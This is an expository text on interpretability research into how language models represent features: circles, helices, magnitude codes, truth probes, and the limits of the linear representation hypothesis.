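Engels and colleagues regard the circle as linear in one respect, because it lies in a two-dimensional subspace and adds to the other features. They therefore propose a version of superposition in which each feature has a small subspace instead of a single direction. Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for each direction it uses at once, so it tends to cover a circle with many directions rather than two. Estimating how many features a model has by counting the autoencoder's dictionary entries could therefore count one circle many times.

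### Points between the weekdays

A position between Monday and Tuesday on the circle might stand for Monday night. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" moved the vector toward Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports similar but small shifts in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far.

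Another test used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" to check whether these shifts affect the model's predictions. Moving the vector halfway to a neighboring day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move outside the plane, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

Prompts that expressed doubt between two days did not fill the gaps either. The vector moved toward the center of the circle while staying close to the line for one of the two days. The weekday circle seems to consist of seven separate clusters, so it is reasonable to count labelings of seven points. Weekdays are discrete, though, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as color to future work.

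### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have an order, and their digits repeat at regular intervals as the numbers increase. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) modeled the activation vector for a number a as a weighted sum of nine functions: a itself, and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A straight line combined with one circle makes a helix, and this model combines the line with four circles, one for each value of T.

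They tested the model on addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99. They ran each problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's vector with the helix's approximation of the right number's vector, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. In GPT-J, the score rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector, 6.13 for a principal-component approximation and 3.09 for a polynomial one. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

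The helix does not capture everything the model uses. Principal components did better than the helix on three other tasks, including dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5.

Several concepts are linearly separable on the helix. The function with period 2 alternates between 1 and −1, so it separates even numbers from odd ones. The circle with period 10 isolates the numbers that share any given last digit, and the straight line separates numbers above 50 from the rest.

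"Is divisible by 3" is not linearly separable in this representation. The numbers 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90 all end in 0, so the functions with periods 2, 5 and 10 stay constant across them. The score can change only through the straight line and the slowest circle, and a sum of those two can cross a threshold at most four times over this range. But divisibility by 3 changes six times, because only 0, 30, 60 and 90 are divisible by 3.

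Cover's formula gives the maximum number of different concepts that a linear probe can separate. One of the nine functions, the sine with period 2, is zero for every whole number, which leaves eight dimensions. Using only these dimensions, a linear probe with a threshold can therefore fit at most about 375 billion of the roughly 10³⁰ labelings of 100 numbers. A probe on the full vectors may be able to fit more.

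Addition on a helix also requires products. For each circle, the cosine for a + b is

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b,

with the angles scaled by 2π/T. This is a bilinear function of the two numbers' coordinates, so a linear step cannot compute it. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads in GPT-J bring both numbers' helices to the last token, where later non-linear layers combine them into a helix for the sum.

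### Sequences stored by magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a code that uses the lengths of vectors. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a single state vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30. Even the smallest network, whose state had 48 numbers, repeated 95% of the sequences perfectly.

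In the small networks, a symbol's vector points in about the same direction wherever the symbol occurs, but its length depends on the symbol's position. Suppose the state is one number. In the first position, A adds 1 and B subtracts 1, while in the second, A adds 0.5 and B subtracts 0.5.

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| AA | 1.5 |
| AB | 0.5 |
| BA | −0.5 |
| BB | −1.5 |

Thresholding the state at zero recovers the first symbol, but no single threshold recovers the second, because its value alternates as the state increases. Once the network has output the first symbol, it can subtract that symbol's contribution from the state, and the sign of the remainder gives the second symbol.

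This code resembles the earlier example of three features with directions 1, 2 and 4. It is still a linear representation in the sense that "A in second place" always adds the same vector, but it is not linearly accessible. Csordás and colleagues call it non-linear because the positions do not have separate subspaces.

They tested three accounts of how the state encodes symbols. For each account, they changed the part of the state that should hold a particular symbol and checked whether the network then output the altered sequence. The table gives the percentage of changes that succeeded.

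| Numbers in the state | Separate subspace for each position | Separate subspace for each pair of neighbors | Length depends on position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

Only the magnitude code explains the smallest networks, while the largest ones also have a separate subspace for each position. Probe results on the 64-dimensional states were consistent with this. Linear and ordinary non-linear probes both failed when they had to output the whole sequence at once, but a probe that removed one symbol at a time was almost perfect. A layer can therefore contain information that neither a linear probe nor a small non-linear network decodes.

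Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks use this code because they lack room for a separate direction for every combination of symbol and position. Separability alone needs less room, since each position could have its own plane, with the 30 symbols spaced evenly around a circle. Nine positions would then take 18 dimensions, and if the circles have radius one, each symbol would be separable from the others with a margin of about 0.01. With 64 dimensions, each position could have seven, which would allow wider margins.

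Other networks of the same size did use separate subspaces when their output symbols were not fed back in as the next inputs during training. The order of decoding therefore seems to matter as well as network size. A magnitude code suits a task in which the network always recovers the symbols in sequence. The experiments do not show whether transformers use anything similar.

### Truth probes on new datasets

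Many researchers have looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. If such a direction existed, a probe fitted to one kind of statement should work on other kinds.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) fitted probes to simple factual statements, then tested them on versions containing "not". From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on the plain statements. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both.

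The earlier point about XORs and new data may explain this. A probe fitted to plain statements can rely partly on whether the city is in the named country. If the early layers represent that fact more strongly than the statement's truth, negated statements get scores with the wrong sign. In the table, the first coordinate is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is 2 if the city is in the country and −2 if it is not.

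| Statement | Vector | Score with weights (1, 2) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, true | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Plain, false | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Negated, true | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The widest-margin probe for plain statements has weights proportional to (1, 2), and it misclassifies every negated statement. The weights (1, 0) classify both plain and negated statements correctly.

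In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed a two-dimensional account of this sort, in which one direction tracks truth in general and the other changes sign when a statement is negated. Fitting both directions to a mixture of plain and negated statements helps to separate the two directions. The final classification can still be linear, as in the table, so a small subspace improves on a single fitted direction by making the right direction easier to find. This addresses negation but does not show that two dimensions are enough for every kind of task.

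Probes have transferred less successfully between different tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) fitted probes to tell right answers from wrong ones on several question-answering datasets. The probes generally failed on new tasks. The similarity between two probes' weights correlated at 0.59 with how well they worked on each other's tasks, and the paper takes this as evidence that truth has different representations in different tasks.

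The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because probes with similar weights give similar answers whatever they measure. Different weights also do not prove that the representations differ. If two coordinates each separate true statements from false ones perfectly, one probe may use only the first coordinate and another only the second. Both probes would classify every statement correctly, even though their weight vectors are perpendicular. The failures on new tasks are therefore better evidence of different representations than the angles between probes.

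*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion, reporting what it calls preliminary evidence that more capable models have consistent truth directions while weaker ones do not, and that probes fitted to simple statements can generalize to logical variations and question answering. The paper cautions that its probes may measure something other than truth, and it did not test whether models use these directions. Because language models learn from human writing, a probe might instead detect what people commonly say. Testing the probe on widespread false beliefs would distinguish this from detecting truth.

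### Noise and shifts from context

The guarantees for sparse features assume that an activation vector contains nothing except the listed features. Suppose it also contains noise, which adds a random error with standard deviation σ to each probe's reading. If the noise is independent of the interference, their variances add. The earlier heuristic for typical inputs then changes from d = 8k·ln m to

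d = 8k·ln m / (1 − 8σ²·ln m).

For a million features with ten active, the required number of dimensions is about 1,100 without noise and 1,500 with σ = 0.05. At σ = 0.095 the denominator reaches zero and no number of dimensions is enough, because adding dimensions reduces interference but not this noise.

The error also depends on the length of the probe vector. A probe that cancels the interference from a similar feature has to be long. If two unit feature vectors are 10 degrees apart, each exact probe has a length of about 5.8, so it multiplies random noise by the same factor.

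Much of the apparent noise may come from context. Gupta and colleagues took 16-token excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and measured the scatter of each day's vectors in the plane of the circle. The scatter was 0.65 times the radius, and neighboring days were 0.90 times the radius apart. They then replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven vectors. The scatter fell to 0.23 times the radius, so most of it came from a shift that affected all seven days equally.

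If the scatter is normally distributed and equal in all directions, about 16% of the original vectors cross the boundary midway to a given neighboring day, compared with only about 0.3% after the subtraction. A linear probe on the full vector could make a similar correction if other coordinates contain information about the shift, but a probe limited to the plane could not.

### Normalization

Transformers usually rescale an activation vector to a standard length before a layer uses it. This does not change the sign of a weighted sum, so probes with a threshold of zero give the same answers, but probes with other thresholds can fail. If k active features each contribute a vector of length one, and these vectors are nearly perpendicular, their sum has a length of about √k. Rescaling the sum to length one reduces each active feature's reading from about 1 to about 1/√k. With 16 active features,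 each reading is about 0.25, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss them all.

A lower threshold solves this problem. The interference shrinks by the same factor, so a threshold halfway between zero and the smallest active reading again needs about 8k·ln m dimensions on typical inputs, where k is now the largest number of active features. But normalization makes vectors that differ only in length identical, so no probe can distinguish them afterward, and a feature's exact value depends on what else is active.

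### Correlated features

Correlations between features can keep interference from canceling. If ten active features each shift the reading of an absent feature by 0.1, the typical error is 0.32 when the signs are random, but 1 when the signs are all the same. An error of 1 is as large as the reading of an active feature. Features that often occur together could cause such errors regularly.

Correlations can also make the task easier. The last word of a sentence can be at most one day of the week, so the model doesn't need to represent every combination of days at that position. A circle can hold all seven days in two dimensions. Gupta and colleagues cite research showing that circular arrangements can arise from correlations in training data.

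If two features always occur together with the same values, the activation vectors are the same as they would be for a single feature whose direction is the sum of the two directions. The number of features is then not well defined, which is why the uniqueness result of Peng and colleagues requires features to occur in different combinations.

### Reconstruction error

A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector as a sum of feature directions, and this sum always leaves out part of the vector. Suppose a vector is the sum of ten perpendicular feature directions of length 1, and the autoencoder leaves out 10% of the vector's squared length. The vector's squared length is 10, so the missing part has length 1, the same as a single feature direction.

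If this missing part lies along a probe's weight vector, it changes the reading by 1, enough to turn a no into a yes. If it has a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, it typically changes the reading by only 1/64. Both cases can have the same reconstruction score, so researchers can't tell from the score whether the guarantees apply. They would have to measure the error along each probe's direction.

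### The strong and weak linear representation hypotheses

The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that neural networks represent features as directions. In their 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues adopt a distinction between two forms of it, which Lewis Smith drew in 2024:

- the strong form states that all features used by neural networks have linear directions;
- the weak form states that some do.

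One counterexample would refute the strong form, and the survey lists several candidates, including the weekday circle, the number helix and the magnitude code. The weak form is almost impossible to refute because it covers only "some" features, so its supporters can always reply that a failed feature is not one of them. The survey finds that most papers rely on the weak form, often to justify methods such as linear probes. The number of new papers using the phrase rose from 2 in 2022 to 447 in 2025.

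The survey's proposed replacement is a claim about one feature at one place in one model. The claim must also specify the distribution of inputs, the correct value y(x) for each input x, and a measure of error. Let emb(x) be the activation vector at that place for input x. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix W and vector b keep the average error between W·emb(x) + b and y(x) at or below a tolerance ε.

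Whether a representation counts as linear can depend on the dataset alone. The survey reports that GloVe word vectors solved 75% of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen" on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one. Whether the circle counts as a counterexample also depends on the choice of y(x). The definition allows y(x) to be a list of numbers, so if it is a weekday's position on the circle, the linear map that Engels and colleagues fitted could meet the definition. If y(x) is instead "Monday, Wednesday or Friday", a probe restricted to the same plane fails.

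A claim that the model uses the representation must also specify an intervention and the change in output that should follow.

According to the survey, the main proofs that training favors linear representations cover only the final layer. But experiments usually find the clearest linear separation in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why.
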